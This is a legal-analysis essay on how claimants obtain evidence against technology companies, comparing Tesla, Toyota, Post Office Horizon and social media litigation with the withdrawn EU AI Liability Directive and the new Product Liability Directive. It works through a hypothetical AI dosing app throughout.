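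Bloom refused the claimants' request to rule against Tesla without a trial, or at least to treat Autopilot as defective. She found that Tesla had been negligent but was not persuaded that it had deliberately hidden or tried to destroy evidence. The claimants also had the data three months before trial, so the delay had wasted their time and money but had not damaged their case. She ordered Tesla to pay the lawyers' and experts' fees connected with the snapshot.

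A state judge was harsher on Tesla in a different Florida case about an alleged suspension fault. Electrek reports that in October 2025 he found that Tesla had "acted willfully or with contumacious and deliberate disregard" for two court orders. A later Electrek article, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, wrongly attributes that finding to the Benavides case.

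### The verdict and the appeal

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67 per cent responsible for the crash and Tesla 33 per cent. According to Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict*, the jury valued the losses at $129 million, so Tesla's share was about $43 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. McGee had already settled. Tesla had refused the claimants' offer to settle for $60 million, Fortune (2025) reports.

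Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026. According to Insurance Journal, she ruled that the trial evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. On July 9, business groups including the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) filed briefs supporting Tesla, as did the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which also filed a brief, lists the appeal as pending.

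The punitive damages look most vulnerable. Tesla argues that Florida law caps them at three times its share of the compensation, which would reduce the total to about $170 million. It also relies on *Tesla v. Banner* (2025), in which a Florida appeals court refused to let the family of a driver killed while using Autopilot seek punitive damages. Before trial, Bloom had found that case different, partly because she saw no evidence in it that Tesla knew of the danger.

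### Did the missing data win the case?

The snapshot helped both sides. In a video made from it, the car detects a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away. At 62 miles per hour, that left roughly 1.9 and 1.3 seconds before impact. The claimants argued that the car should have warned McGee or braked. Tesla's lawyer told the jury that the video was "amazingly helpful" to the company because it showed that an attentive driver would have had time to react.

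The recovered data also supported the claim that Tesla should have blocked Autopilot on unsuitable roads. Electrek reports that the car's map marked the area as a restricted zone for automatic steering, but Autopilot stayed on at full speed.

But the claimants already had a design case before they found the file, and their lawyers had been preparing to go to trial without it. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes the June 2025 ruling that let the case go ahead. McGee had triggered 23 "strikeouts" in three months by ignoring warnings to pay attention, and each one disabled Autopilot only until he put the car in park and back into drive. The jury could also consider Tesla's marketing, including chief executive Elon Musk's statements about "superhuman sensors".

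How the data went missing may have influenced the jury more than the data itself. Tesla (2025) complains in its motion for a new trial that three witnesses testified only about this, and that the claimants' lawyers told jurors the company's behaviour showed "consciousness of guilt". Bloom had ruled that the handling of the data could not justify punitive damages, but she let the lawyers make this argument about whether the car was defective. Mary Cummings, an expert witness for the claimants, told reporters afterwards that she thought the jury had awarded punitive damages because of a cover-up.

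Tesla has a reason to blame the verdict on this evidence, because it wants a new trial, and Cummings was not on the jury. Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025) reports on a webinar held days after the verdict, where two outside specialists emphasised Autopilot's design and marketing, though they had not yet seen the trial transcripts. They also noted that the victims were bystanders who had never agreed to Tesla's terms. The design evidence could probably have supported some liability without the snapshot. It is much less clear that the jury would have awarded $200 million in punitive damages if Tesla had handed over the file in 2019.

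### Toyota's source code

One of those specialists, the engineer Philip Koopman, had also testified in *Bookout v. Toyota* (2013). In September 2007, Jean Bookout was leaving an Oklahoma highway when her 2005 Toyota Camry sped up. She pulled the parking brake and left a long skid mark, but the car hit an embankment. She was seriously injured, and her passenger, Barbara Schwarz, died.

In a case against Toyota, the plaintiff's lawyers argued that software had opened the throttle. Toyota let their experts read the source code only in a guarded room in Maryland, on computers with no internet connection. The software engineer Michael Barr and his colleagues worked there for more than a year and produced a report of about 800 pages.

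Barr testified that one program on the engine computer, called "Task X" in court to protect Toyota's secrets, both controlled the throttle and ran several of the safety checks. A change to a single bit of memory could stop the program, which would leave the throttle open and disable the checks meant to catch the problem. He tested this on Camrys by stopping the program. In some conditions, the driver had to take their foot off the brake before a backup would close the throttle, which few people would do in an accelerating car. Koopman criticised the overall safety design, including the use of thousands of variables that any part of the software could change.

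NASA had investigated Toyota's electronics for the US government and reported in 2011 that it had found no electronic fault that could explain the dangerous cases of sudden acceleration. It added that this did not prove there was no such fault. Barr said NASA had wrongly believed the computer's memory was protected against such errors, and had not seen the code on a second chip. Toyota replied that nobody had shown the fault happening by itself on a real road, and that Bookout had probably pressed the wrong pedal.

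Barr could not prove that the program had failed in Bookout's car, because such a failure would leave no trace after a restart. The jury still found against Toyota, awarding $1.5 million to Bookout and $1.5 million to Schwarz's family. It also found that Toyota had acted with reckless disregard, but the company settled before the jury could decide on punitive damages. Toyota soon started negotiating settlements in hundreds of similar injury cases.

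Two larger payments by Toyota are weak evidence about the software. In 2012, before the Bookout trial, Toyota agreed to a settlement worth more than $1 billion with owners whose cars had lost value. In 2014, it paid the US government $1.2 billion for misleading the public about floor mats and sticking pedals.

The woman with lithium poisoning could use the same kind of proof. Barr showed that a dangerous failure was possible, and the skid mark suggested that Bookout had been trying to stop. A replay could show how often the model doubles a dose, and her screenshots show that it did so once. But her expert could not use Barr's main method, which was to read the source code and work out what happens when one program stops, because nobody can yet read a model's weights that way.

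### The Post Office's error records

Most of the self-employed subpostmasters who run Britain's local post offices had no independent record that could prove that Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system, was wrong. The Post Office introduced Horizon from 1999, and the technology company Fujitsu ran it. When Horizon showed that money was missing, the Post Office demanded that subpostmasters repay it and prosecuted many of them. More than 900 people were convicted in cases based on Horizon data, most of them prosecuted by the Post Office.

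English law made it harder for subpostmasters to defend themselves. Until 2000, a prosecutor who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that rule, partly because it was burdensome for ordinary records. Courts then presumed that a computer was working unless someone produced evidence that it was not. A subpostmaster therefore had to find evidence of a fault in a system whose fault records Fujitsu held.

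One of those records was the Known Error Log, in which Fujitsu's staff described Horizon's problems and how to deal with them. In *Bates v. Post Office*, a civil suit by 555 claimants, the Post Office at first disputed that the log existed and resisted disclosing it. Once the claimants' expert had access to the log and Fujitsu's support records, he could link particular bugs to shortfalls in branch accounts.

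In December 2019, Mr Justice Fraser ruled that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls and that its older version was not remotely robust. He compared the Post Office's insistence that Horizon was reliable to maintaining that the earth is flat. He also found that Fujitsu's staff could change branch accounts remotely, which the Post Office had denied for years.

Days before that ruling, the Post Office had settled for £57.75 million. Lawyers and the investors who had funded the case took about £46 million, leaving roughly £20,000 for each claimant. Appeal courts later overturned dozens of convictions. In 2024 Parliament quashed hundreds more, and the government set up further compensation schemes.

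In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on replacing the presumption in criminal cases. It recognised that a rule suited to a breathalyser might not suit a complex accounting system. The consultation did not cover civil cases, so a change limited to criminal trials would not directly help someone suing an AI company.

Horizon is more like a hosted AI model than a car is, because the company that ran it could change the software and kept the central records. The subpostmasters' experience also shows the danger of a presumption that favours the party with the records. If a court presumed that the health app's log was accurate, the woman would need other evidence, such as her screenshots, to challenge it.

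### Social media companies' own research

In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, leaked internal research on how Instagram affected teenagers. The leak helped the thousands of families, school districts and states that have since sued social media companies. Courts grouped many of the cases so that lawyers could share the evidence they obtained.

The first of the grouped California cases to reach a jury concerned a 20-year-old woman known as K.G.M., who said she had become addicted to YouTube and Instagram as a child. TikTok and Snap settled with her before the trial. Jurors saw an internal estimate from Meta, which owns Instagram, that about four million children under 13 were using the app in 2015, although it did not allow them. They also heard about Project Myst, a Meta survey of teenagers and parents, which found that parental supervision had little connection with how well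 teenagers controlled their use of social media.

On March 25, 2026, the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent. It awarded $3 million in compensation, with Meta responsible for 70 per cent, and another $3 million in punitive damages. Both companies said they would appeal. Meta had used K.G.M.'s medical and family history to argue that her difficulties came from her home life. Even when internal research shows what a company knew about millions of users, it cannot show what harmed one of them.

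A day earlier, a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million in civil penalties for misleading people about children's safety on its platforms. The state had internal documents, and its investigators had also created accounts posing as children and recorded what happened on them. An injured person's expert could also create test accounts on a health app before asking the company for anything, although the app might have changed since the injury.

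### The cases nobody remembers

Famous victories are a biased sample because they leave out any case in which the claimants never learned that the maker had the evidence, and nobody can count those cases. In Benavides, the police happened to keep the car's computers for five years. If the police had thrown them away, the claimants might never have learned that Tesla had the snapshot, and the case might have looked like one in which the data never existed.

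A settlement may mean that the claimants had strong evidence, but it can also stop the public from seeing that evidence. Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historic $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026) reports that Tesla settled at least four other Autopilot suits after the Miami verdict. Tesla settled another in September 2026, over a fatal crash into a parked fire truck, according to Lambert (2026) in *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial*.

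Claimants can also get a damaging document and still lose. In 2019 Micah Lee's Tesla Model 3 swerved off a California freeway, hit a tree and caught fire. Lee died, and two passengers sued for $400 million. Their lawyer cited Tesla's internal safety analysis from 2017, which he said identified a defect that made the cars swerve unexpectedly (Nayak, 2023, *Tesla convinces jury its Autopilot wasn't at fault*). Tesla replied that Lee had been drinking, that nothing proved Autopilot was on, and that only a person could have turned the wheel so sharply. In October 2023 a jury in Riverside sided with Tesla.

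The analysis might have shown that Tesla knew about a fault, but the passengers also had to prove that the fault had caused this crash. The woman with lithium poisoning could lose for the same reason. An email warning that the model sometimes doubled doses would be excellent evidence of what the company knew, but would not prove that she had typed the right tablet strength.

Toyota also won a case in October 2013, shortly before it lost to Bookout. A Los Angeles jury cleared the company in the death of Noriko Uno, whose Camry had sped out of control after another car hit it. Her family's case focused on the lack of a system that lets the brake override the accelerator, not on the hidden software fault that Barr described.

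### What an AI claimant could copy

| Case | How the evidence came out | How long it took | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benavides | An outside expert recovered it from the car | Over five years from the crash; over six to the verdict | $243 million, under appeal |
| Bookout | Experts read the source code in a secure room | Six years from the crash to the verdict | $3 million, then a settlement |
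| Horizon | A large group obtained the error records in court | About 20 years from Horizon's launch to the ruling | £57.75 million, mostly spent on costs and funding |
| K.G.M. | A leak, then discovery shared among many cases | More than three years after courts grouped the cases | $6 million |
| Riverside | The claimants cited an internal safety analysis | Four years from the crash to the verdict | Nothing |

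These claimants either had a lot of money at stake or shared the cost with others. Tesla had to repay the cost of recovering the snapshot, but the claimants first had to find lawyers and experts willing to do the work. Someone with a smaller injury might not find any. If several people had received dangerous doses from the same app, their lawyers could share an expert, one set of replays and the documents they obtained.

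The biggest difference is that a car leaves hardware behind. Koopman advises people in serious Tesla crashes to make sure nobody touches the computer. Mike Nelson, a lawyer, tells them to ask their insurer to keep the car, which it may otherwise sell for parts. But keeping the hardware may not help for much longer. The hacker who found the snapshot told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has since tightened access, and that he could not recover the data from a similar crash today.

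A hosted model leaves the user with much less evidence. The woman's phone may contain a copy of the conversation, and an examiner might recover parts of it even after she deleted the app. The phone would not contain the system prompt, the model or any safety flags that the companies recorded on their own servers.

The app company's servers could supply evidence, as the car's computer did in Benavides. When the app sent her question to the developer's model, both companies could have recorded the time and a request number. If the developer says it has no log, the app company's record could prove that the request arrived and help the developer find its own record. The app company would have a reason to produce its record if it wanted to blame the developer. Families suing OpenAI over ChatGPT usually have no second company that might hold such a record.

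The woman's lawyer should also ask how each company searched for her conversation. Tesla searched using two identifiers and found nothing, although the file was on its servers. A sworn list of the systems, account numbers and dates the developer searched would make a similar mistake easier to spot. The lawyer should also ask for lists of known faults, whatever the company calls them, because an engineer's note about doubled doses might be in a bug tracker that nobody thinks of as a safety record.

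## What did the EU's AI Liability Directive propose?

On 28 September 2022, the European Commission proposed two laws on harm caused by AI. One became the new Product Liability Directive, which covers defective products. The other, the AI Liability Directive, would have covered harm caused by careless companies, but it never became law.

The European Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2022) would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. It would also have required courts to presume a causal link that claimants find especially hard to prove. It would not have created a new right to sue. An injured person would still have relied on her own country's law of fault, which would have defined fault and damage and set the standard of proof. Countries could also have kept or adopted rules that helped claimants more.

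The Commission described rebuttable presumptions as "the least interventionist tool". It decided against reversing the whole burden of proof because it feared that greater liability would discourage companies from developing and using AI. In 2020 the European Parliament had asked for strict liability for operators of high-risk systems, but the Commission left that question for a review several years later.

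### Getting the evidence

Article 3 would have allowed disclosure orders only for high-risk systems, because those are the systems the AI Act requires companies to keep records on. A court could have ordered disclosure from a system's provider, another company that had taken on the provider's duties, or an organisation that used the system, such as a hospital.

| Situation | What the injured person had to do first | If the company disobeyed the order |
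|---|---|---|
| She had not sued yet | Ask the company for the evidence, be refused, and show the court facts and evidence that made her claim plausible | No presumption against the company |
| She had sued the company that held the evidence | Ask the court for an order | The court would presume that the company had breached its duty |
| She had sued one company, but another held the evidence | Make all proportionate attempts to get it from the company she had sued | No presumption against either company |

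The woman with lithium poisoning could have asked the app company for its lithium tests before suing. If it refused, she could have taken her screenshots and hospital file to a judge. This would have been a big change in countries that have nothing like American discovery.

The judge could have ordered the company to disclose only what was necessary and proportionate, such as the parts of a test report that dealt with drug doses. If the report contained trade secrets, the judge could have limited how many people saw it or attended the hearings, much as an American judge can with a protective order. The company could also have challenged the order.

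If the company defied the order after the woman sued, the court would have presumed that it had breached the duty of care in question unless it proved otherwise. The same presumption would have applied if the company deleted evidence that the court had told it to preserve. Unlike a plaintiff seeking an adverse inference under Rule 37(e), she would not have had to prove intent.

But the court could have presumed only a breach of duty. If the company withheld its lithium tests, the judge would have presumed that it had not tested properly. If it withheld the conversation log, the judge would not have presumed that she typed the right tablet strength, because what she typed has nothing to do with the company's duty. The 2019 expert group's proposal on missing logs would have covered what she typed too.

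Li and Schütte argue in *The Proposed EU Artificial Intelligence Liability Directive* that a company outside the lawsuit would have had no incentive to obey an order, because refusing would not have disadvantaged it. This goes a little too far, since the proposal noted that national courts have other ways to enforce their orders, but they are right that the presumption itself would have put no pressure on such a company.

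This could have been a serious problem in the lithium case. The app company would probably have been the provider. The developer only supplied the model, and it is unclear whether Article 3 would have applied to the developer. A study for the European Parliament later recommended extending the directive to general-purpose AI, according to *AI liability directive*, the Parliament's timeline of the proposal.

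### Presuming that the fault affected the answer

Article 4 dealt with the link between a company's fault and what its AI produced. Suppose the app company had trained the model further on medical answers that no pharmacist had checked. The woman's case would then have had three main steps.

| What had to be true | Who had to prove it |
|---|---|
| The company was at fault for using unchecked answers | The woman, unless the company had defied a disclosure order |
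| The unchecked answers led to the dangerous schedule | The court would presume this if it was reasonably likely, and the company could try to disprove it |
| The schedule, and not the ibuprofen, poisoned her | The woman |

The presumption in the second row would have helped her a lot. No expert can yet reliably trace a wrong dose to particular training data, so without the presumption she might have proved that the company was careless and still lost. The company could have rebutted the presumption by showing that its fault could not have caused the damage. For example, it might have retrained the model without the unchecked answers to show that the model made the same mistake just as often.

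The third row shows the proposal's limits. The woman would still have needed a toxicologist to rule out the ibuprofen, and her own country's standard of proof would have applied.

The first row could have been difficult too. Against the provider of a high-risk system, only five kinds of failure under the AI Act would have triggered the presumption:

- using training, validation or test data that did not meet the Act's quality standards
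- making the system insufficiently transparent
- designing it so that people could not oversee it effectively
- failing to make it accurate, robust and secure enough for its purpose
- failing to correct, withdraw or recall it promptly when it broke the rules

Failing to register the system would not have counted, because a missing registration does not change what an AI tells a patient.

A claimant harmed by a system that was not high-risk, a group that probably includes general chatbots, could have relied on a breach of any legal duty directly meant to prevent that kind of harm. But a judge would have applied the presumption only if it was "excessively difficult" for her to prove the link herself, and she could not have used Article 3 to get the evidence. A family suing over a chatbot's advice would therefore have had less help than the woman with the dosing app.

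For high-risk systems, a company could have avoided the presumption by showing that the claimant had reasonable access to enough evidence and expertise to prove the link. The Commission hoped this would encourage companies to hand over their records. But the app company might have given the woman thousands of pages and then argued that she no longer needed the presumption. Hacker (2023), in *The European AI Liability Directives*, notes that the text did not settle whether expertise counted as accessible if the claimant had to hire an expensive expert.

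### Would it have covered bad advice?

Recital 15, in the proposal's introduction, could have excluded the lithium case. It said there was no need to cover damage caused by a person's own assessment and action when the AI had "only provided information or advice". The app gave the woman a schedule, and she decided to follow it.

The companies would surely have made this argument, but the recital's reason did not fit her case. When a doctor misreads good advice from an AI, the mistake comes after the AI's output, so a patient can prove what went wrong without explaining how the AI produced it. In the lithium case, the alleged mistake came before the AI's answer, and the woman would have had to show that it led to that answer. Li and Schütte likewise think that a patient could have used the directive against the maker of a diagnostic tool that gave a doctor bad advice, but not against a doctor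 who merely misjudged that advice.

Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) suggests another way around the recital. In the *Schufa* case, the EU's Court of Justice considered how strongly a business relied on an automated credit score in deciding whether to accept a customer. By analogy, if the AI had largely shaped a person's assessment, a court could have held that the assessment did not cause the harm. An example would be a patient who follows a dosing schedule exactly.

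### Criticisms from people who wanted more

Hacker, a law professor at the European University Viadrina, called the Commission's approach "half-hearted". He thought the Commission was wrong to borrow the AI Act's list of high-risk systems, because a system can pose a small risk to society but a large one to a few people. If an AI seriously harmed five people in a country of a million, lawmakers might not class it as high-risk, but those five people would still need compensation.

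Hacker also found a gap in the causation rule. The court would have presumed only that a company's fault had affected the AI's output, but some safeguards work after the AI has produced its answer. For example, the app company might have had a duty to have a pharmacist check each schedule before a patient saw it. The model would have written the same schedule with or without this check, so the company could easily have rebutted the presumption. The woman would have needed a presumption that the missing check had caused her injury.

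Hacker raised a related problem with Article 3, which covered only evidence that a company had at its disposal. A company that had illegally failed to keep records could have claimed it had nothing to disclose. He proposed extending the duty to evidence that the company was legally required to have, even if it had to create the missing documents. This would work for a missing accuracy test, which the company could run later if it still had the old model. It would not work for a conversation that the software never recorded, because nobody could recreate it.

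Even a claimant who got the documents might not have understood them. Ziosi, Mökander and colleagues (2023) argue in *The EU AI Liability Directive (AILD)* that the proposal would have replaced the burden of proving fault with the burden of getting and interpreting evidence. Companies write AI Act documentation for regulators and engineers, so the woman would have had to pay an expert to find a breach in it. Hacker wanted companies to provide information that a lawyer without technical training could use. That would help, but a company can slant a plain summary more easily than test results.

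Ziosi and colleagues' most basic objection is that people cannot ask for evidence about a harm they have not noticed. In their example, an automated system shows a woman fewer well-paid jobs than it shows men. She receives no rejection letter and cannot see the advertisements the men saw. Ziosi and colleagues recommend encouraging companies to share information with independent auditors, so that groups at higher risk of errors or bias can be warned. A disclosure rule that starts with an individual's request could not have provided these warnings.

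Someone who did suspect harm could still have faced the same circular problem as American claimants. Li and Schütte point out that the directive applied only to damage caused by an AI, but a claimant might have needed the company's evidence to show that an AI had caused the damage. The requirement to show a plausible claim before getting evidence could have caused the same trouble. Hacker proposed letting claimants request evidence once they showed that they had suffered damage and that an AI was involved, unless they were the company's competitors. The woman's screenshots and hospital file would easily have met that test.

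The effect would also have varied between countries. In France, a person who has a contract with a company generally has to sue it under that contract, and the proposal did not cover contract claims. Li and Schütte think French claimants could therefore have used the directive only against companies they had no contract with. The woman had accepted the app's terms of use, so she might have been able to use the directive against the developer but not against the app company.

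Hacker himself favored strict liability for high-risk systems that should never hurt anyone, such as medical AI, and rebuttable presumptions for systems that inevitably disadvantage some people, such as credit scoring. Under his plan, the woman would not have had to prove that either company was careless.

### Opposition and withdrawal

Businesses and several governments thought the proposal did too much, arguing mainly that the new Product Liability Directive already covered software. The *Statement on the AI Liability Directive* (2024) from DIGITALEUROPE, a technology industry group, called the proposal "simply not needed" and said nobody had given an example of a case that required it. Insurance Europe's *Updated key messages on AILD* warned that two overlapping sets of rules could leave victims unsure which to use.

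France led the opposition among governments. Critics complained of conflicts with national law and a lack of court cases (Bertuzzi, 2024, *France leads charge in effort to torpedo EU's AI Liability Directive*). Even governments that supported the directive's aim worried that the text was too complicated and did not match the AI Act, which could create legal uncertainty. At a meeting on 11 November 2024, many countries said they saw no added value in the directive, with France, Italy and Denmark the most vocal (Bertuzzi, 2024, *EU countries voice opposition to draft European AI Liability Directive*).

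The overlap argument is strong for physical injuries. The woman with lithium poisoning could sue under product liability law without proving fault, so she would lose relatively little without the AI Liability Directive. The argument is much weaker for discrimination, invasions of privacy and purely financial losses, which the Product Liability Directive does not cover. The lack of court cases is also weak evidence that the AI Liability Directive was unnecessary, because people who cannot get evidence are less likely to sue.

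The Commission had presented the proposal as good for business. It cited a survey in which 43 per cent of companies that planned to use AI but had not yet done so named liability as an external obstacle. It estimated that more uniform rules would add between €500 million and €1.1 billion to the value of the EU's AI market. But because the proposal left the main rules of liability to each country, companies would still have needed lawyers in each one. Verfassungsblog therefore concludes that the withdrawal hurt victims more than businesses.

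The Commission announced on 11 February 2025 that it planned to withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". The announcement came shortly after US Vice President JD Vance criticised European regulation of AI at a summit in Paris. According to Verfassungsblog, American pressure may have played a part, but the proposal was already in trouble. In April, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told members of the European Parliament that a directive would not have produced uniform rules, because "member states implement the rules in different ways" (Euronews, 2025). She said she preferred regulations, which apply directly in every country.

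Members of the Parliament disagreed about whether to save the proposal. Its legal affairs committee was still working on it under the German conservative Axel Voss. In May the internal market committee called the directive premature and unnecessary, and asked for it to be rejected. BABL AI's *European Parliament Committee Opposes AI Liability Directive, Citing Innovation Risks* reports that this committee criticised the Commission for relying on hypothetical cases. The committee also feared that investors who pay for lawsuits in return for a share of the winnings would exploit the directive, and that small companies would struggle with the procedures.

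The withdrawal became official on 6 October 2025. EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025) notes that the Commission said it would consider whether to make a revised proposal or take a different approach.

### What is left for discrimination and financial loss

Someone who suffers discrimination or a purely financial loss because of an AI now depends mainly on national law. In discrimination cases, though, EU rules require the company to disprove discrimination once the claimant has shown facts that suggest it. In *Meister* (2012), the Court of Justice held that a rejected job applicant had no right to the employer's information about the person it hired, but that a court could count a refusal to provide any information against the employer. Hacker warns that many people cannot gather even the facts needed to suggest discrimination.

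Data protection law offers another way to get evidence. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, a person can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The Court of Justice of the European Union decided *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) 16 days after the Commission announced the directive's withdrawal. In that case, a mobile phone company had turned down a customer because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Antunes (2025) reports that Dun & Bradstreet gave the customer only a limited explanation and relied on trade secrecy.

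The court held that the company had to explain the procedure and principles it had actually used, in terms the customer could understand. The company did not have to hand over the algorithm, and a complicated formula would not have been an adequate explanation. The court suggested that a company could instead explain how much different personal data would have changed the result. A rejected borrower could learn, for example, that she would have got the loan if she had lived at her address for longer.

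A company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* describes this as a review behind closed doors. Austria had a law that generally denied access when trade secrets were at stake, and datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* reports that the EU's Court of Justice found it incompatible with EU law.

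The right to an explanation can help someone understand a decision about herself, but it is a poor substitute for disclosure in a lawsuit. A borrower who suspects sex discrimination needs to know how the system scored men and women in general, and an explanation of her own score may not show that. The right probably would not help the woman with lithium poisoning either, because the app gave her advice and did not make a decision about her. She could still use data protection law to ask for a copy of her conversation, but not for the company's lithium tests.

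## What does the EU's new product liability law let courts presume?

The other law that the Commission proposed in September 2022 did pass. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the new Product Liability Directive, replaces rules from 1985 and covers products that reach the EU market from 9 December 2026. It lets a court order a company to disclose evidence, and requires the court to presume a defect, a causal link or both in five situations. No court had applied it by 5 December 2026, so nobody knows how generously judges will read it.

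Liability is strict, so the woman with lithium poisoning would have to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety the public can expect or the law requires.

### Is a dosing schedule a product?

The directive counts software as a product. According to the recitals in its introduction, this includes AI systems and programs that run in the cloud, and a company that provides an AI system is a manufacturer. This applies whether or not the user paid. Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers supply it outside any commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial app is liable for defects in that software.

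Only people can claim, not companies, although heirs can take over a dead person's claim. They can claim for three kinds of damage:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised harm to mental health
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and anything used only for work
- destruction or corruption of data that the person does not use for work

The woman's injury qualifies, unlike discrimination or a purely financial loss, and the app's terms of use cannot limit what she recovers.

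She could sue both the app company, as maker of the app, and the developer, as maker of a defective component. If both are liable, she can collect the full amount from either. The developer is not liable if it proves that the app company's design or instructions caused the defect, for example a system prompt telling the model never to refuse a dosing question. If a company is based outside the EU, she can also sue its importer or its authorised representative in the EU.

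Her claim could still fail before any presumption mattered, because recital 13 excludes information. In *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, an opinion for the German parliament's legal affairs committee, Wagner (2026) concludes that the directive does not cover grossly wrong medical advice from a chatbot, even when it injures someone. Wagner, a law professor at Humboldt University in Berlin, applies the reasoning of *Krone* (2021). In that case, an Austrian newspaper told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction. The EU's Court of Justice held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

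The woman can reasonably answer that the app's whole purpose was to work out a schedule from what she typed, whereas the newspaper printed the same advice for everyone. Recital 13 describes software as capable of causing damage "through its execution", and recital 17 treats live traffic data for a navigation system as part of the product. Wagner himself acknowledges that *Krone* relied on a distinction between products and services that is now less secure, because the new directive covers some services.

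He still supports the exclusion, because judges cannot easily weigh freedom of information against personal rights when they can only ask whether a product is defective. That concern is serious when a chatbot defames someone, but weak when an app calculates a drug dose for one patient. A general chatbot that mentions lithium in a long conversation looks more like the newspaper, so the dosing app is the easier case. The Court of Justice will probably have to settle the point. If it agrees with Wagner, industry groups were wrong to argue that product liability law made the withdrawn AI Liability Directive unnecessary, at least for injuries like hers.

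### The start date and later updates

As first published, the directive applied to products marketed "after 9 December 2026" and the old rules continued to apply to products marketed before that date, so neither would have covered a product marketed on 9 December. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, published in the EU's Official Journal in May 2026, fixed this by changing the wording to "after 8 December 2026".

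Which rules apply depends on when the product launched rather than when the injury happened. If the health app launched in November 2026 and gave the woman her schedule in 2028, the old rules would apply, unless the company had substantially modified the app in between. Lawyers disputed whether software counted as a product under the old rules, which had no disclosure duty and no list of presumptions.

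Product safety laws determine which modifications are substantial. If they set no threshold, a change is substantial when it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its original risk assessment, and also creates a new hazard, changes the existing one or raises the level of risk. Under recital 40, a software update or an AI system's continued learning can be a substantial modification. The modified product then counts as launched on the day of the change.

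Adding dosing advice to an app that had only reminded patients to take their tablets would probably meet these conditions, but fixing a spelling mistake would not. Replacing the app's model with a newer one is a harder case, because the company could argue that it had foreseen better models in its risk assessment. The woman would need to see that assessment to dispute this, and the new disclosure duty would not help her get it if the old rules still governed her case.

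A manufacturer also remains responsible for a product after launch as long as it can update it. It cannot avoid liability by proving that a later update introduced the defect, or that the danger arose from its failure to supply a necessary safety update. Recital 32 adds that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should be liable for the harm that behaviour causes. But the release of a safer model after the woman's injury does not by itself prove the old one was defective.

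### Getting records under Article 9

Article 9 applies only once the woman has sued. She must present enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. The defendant must then disclose the relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal". Her screenshots and hospital file should be enough, although the directive does not define plausibility.

This duty covers every kind of product, whereas the withdrawn directive would have limited disclosure to high-risk AI. But the duty is weaker in that it gives the woman no right to evidence before she sues, or from a company she has not sued. Recital 43 leaves both matters to national law. Suing only the app company would again be unwise, because she might then be unable to get the developer's test results.

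The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and must consider the interests of people outside the case, such as other patients whose conversations are in the logs. It can protect trade secrets much as the withdrawn directive would have allowed, for example by releasing only a redacted copy. Wagner wants Germany to go further by creating a closed procedure for examining secret evidence.

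Two other powers could help a claimant who cannot afford much expert time. A court can require a company to present evidence in an "easily understandable manner" if the cost and effort are proportionate. Under recital 42, evidence also includes new documents the company makes by compiling or classifying what it already has. A judge could therefore order the developer to find the lithium answers in its logs and separate the safe from the dangerous. A replay may go beyond this power, since it generates new answers instead of sorting existing ones. The woman could argue that the old model is itself evidence at the developer's disposal, and request supervised access for her expert.

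The companies can demand evidence from her too, if they show that they need it to defend themselves. They might ask for her pharmacy receipts, to see how much ibuprofen she bought, or for the rest of the conversation on her phone. The directive creates no presumption against a claimant who refuses, so national law would decide the consequences.

### How each presumption would work

Article 10 leaves the burden of proof with the injured person, under her own country's standard of proof. It then lists the situations in which the court must presume part of her case. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

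| Paragraph of Article 10 | What the woman would have to show | What the court would presume | How a company might rebut it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2(a), non-disclosure | The company failed to disclose relevant evidence, such as its lithium tests | The app was defective | Prove with other evidence that the app was as safe as the public could expect |
| 2(b), safety rules | The app broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury | The app was defective | Show that the breach did not affect the safety of its dosing advice |
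| 2(c), obvious malfunction | An obvious malfunction during normal use caused the poisoning | The app was defective | Produce a log showing that the schedule was right for the tablet strength she typed |
| 3, typical damage | The app was defective, and such a defect typically causes lithium poisoning | The defect caused the poisoning | Show that she did not follow the schedule, or that something else poisoned her |
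| 4, excessive difficulty | Even after disclosure, proof is excessively difficult, but her account is likely | A defect, causation, or both | Show that she could have proved the point from the records, or that her account is wrong |

The presumption after non-disclosure is powerful because the court presumes that the product was defective, whereas the withdrawn directive would have let it presume only a breach of duty. Again, the woman would not have to prove that the company meant to hide anything. The company could still try to prove that its app was safe, but that would be hard without producing the test results it had withheld.

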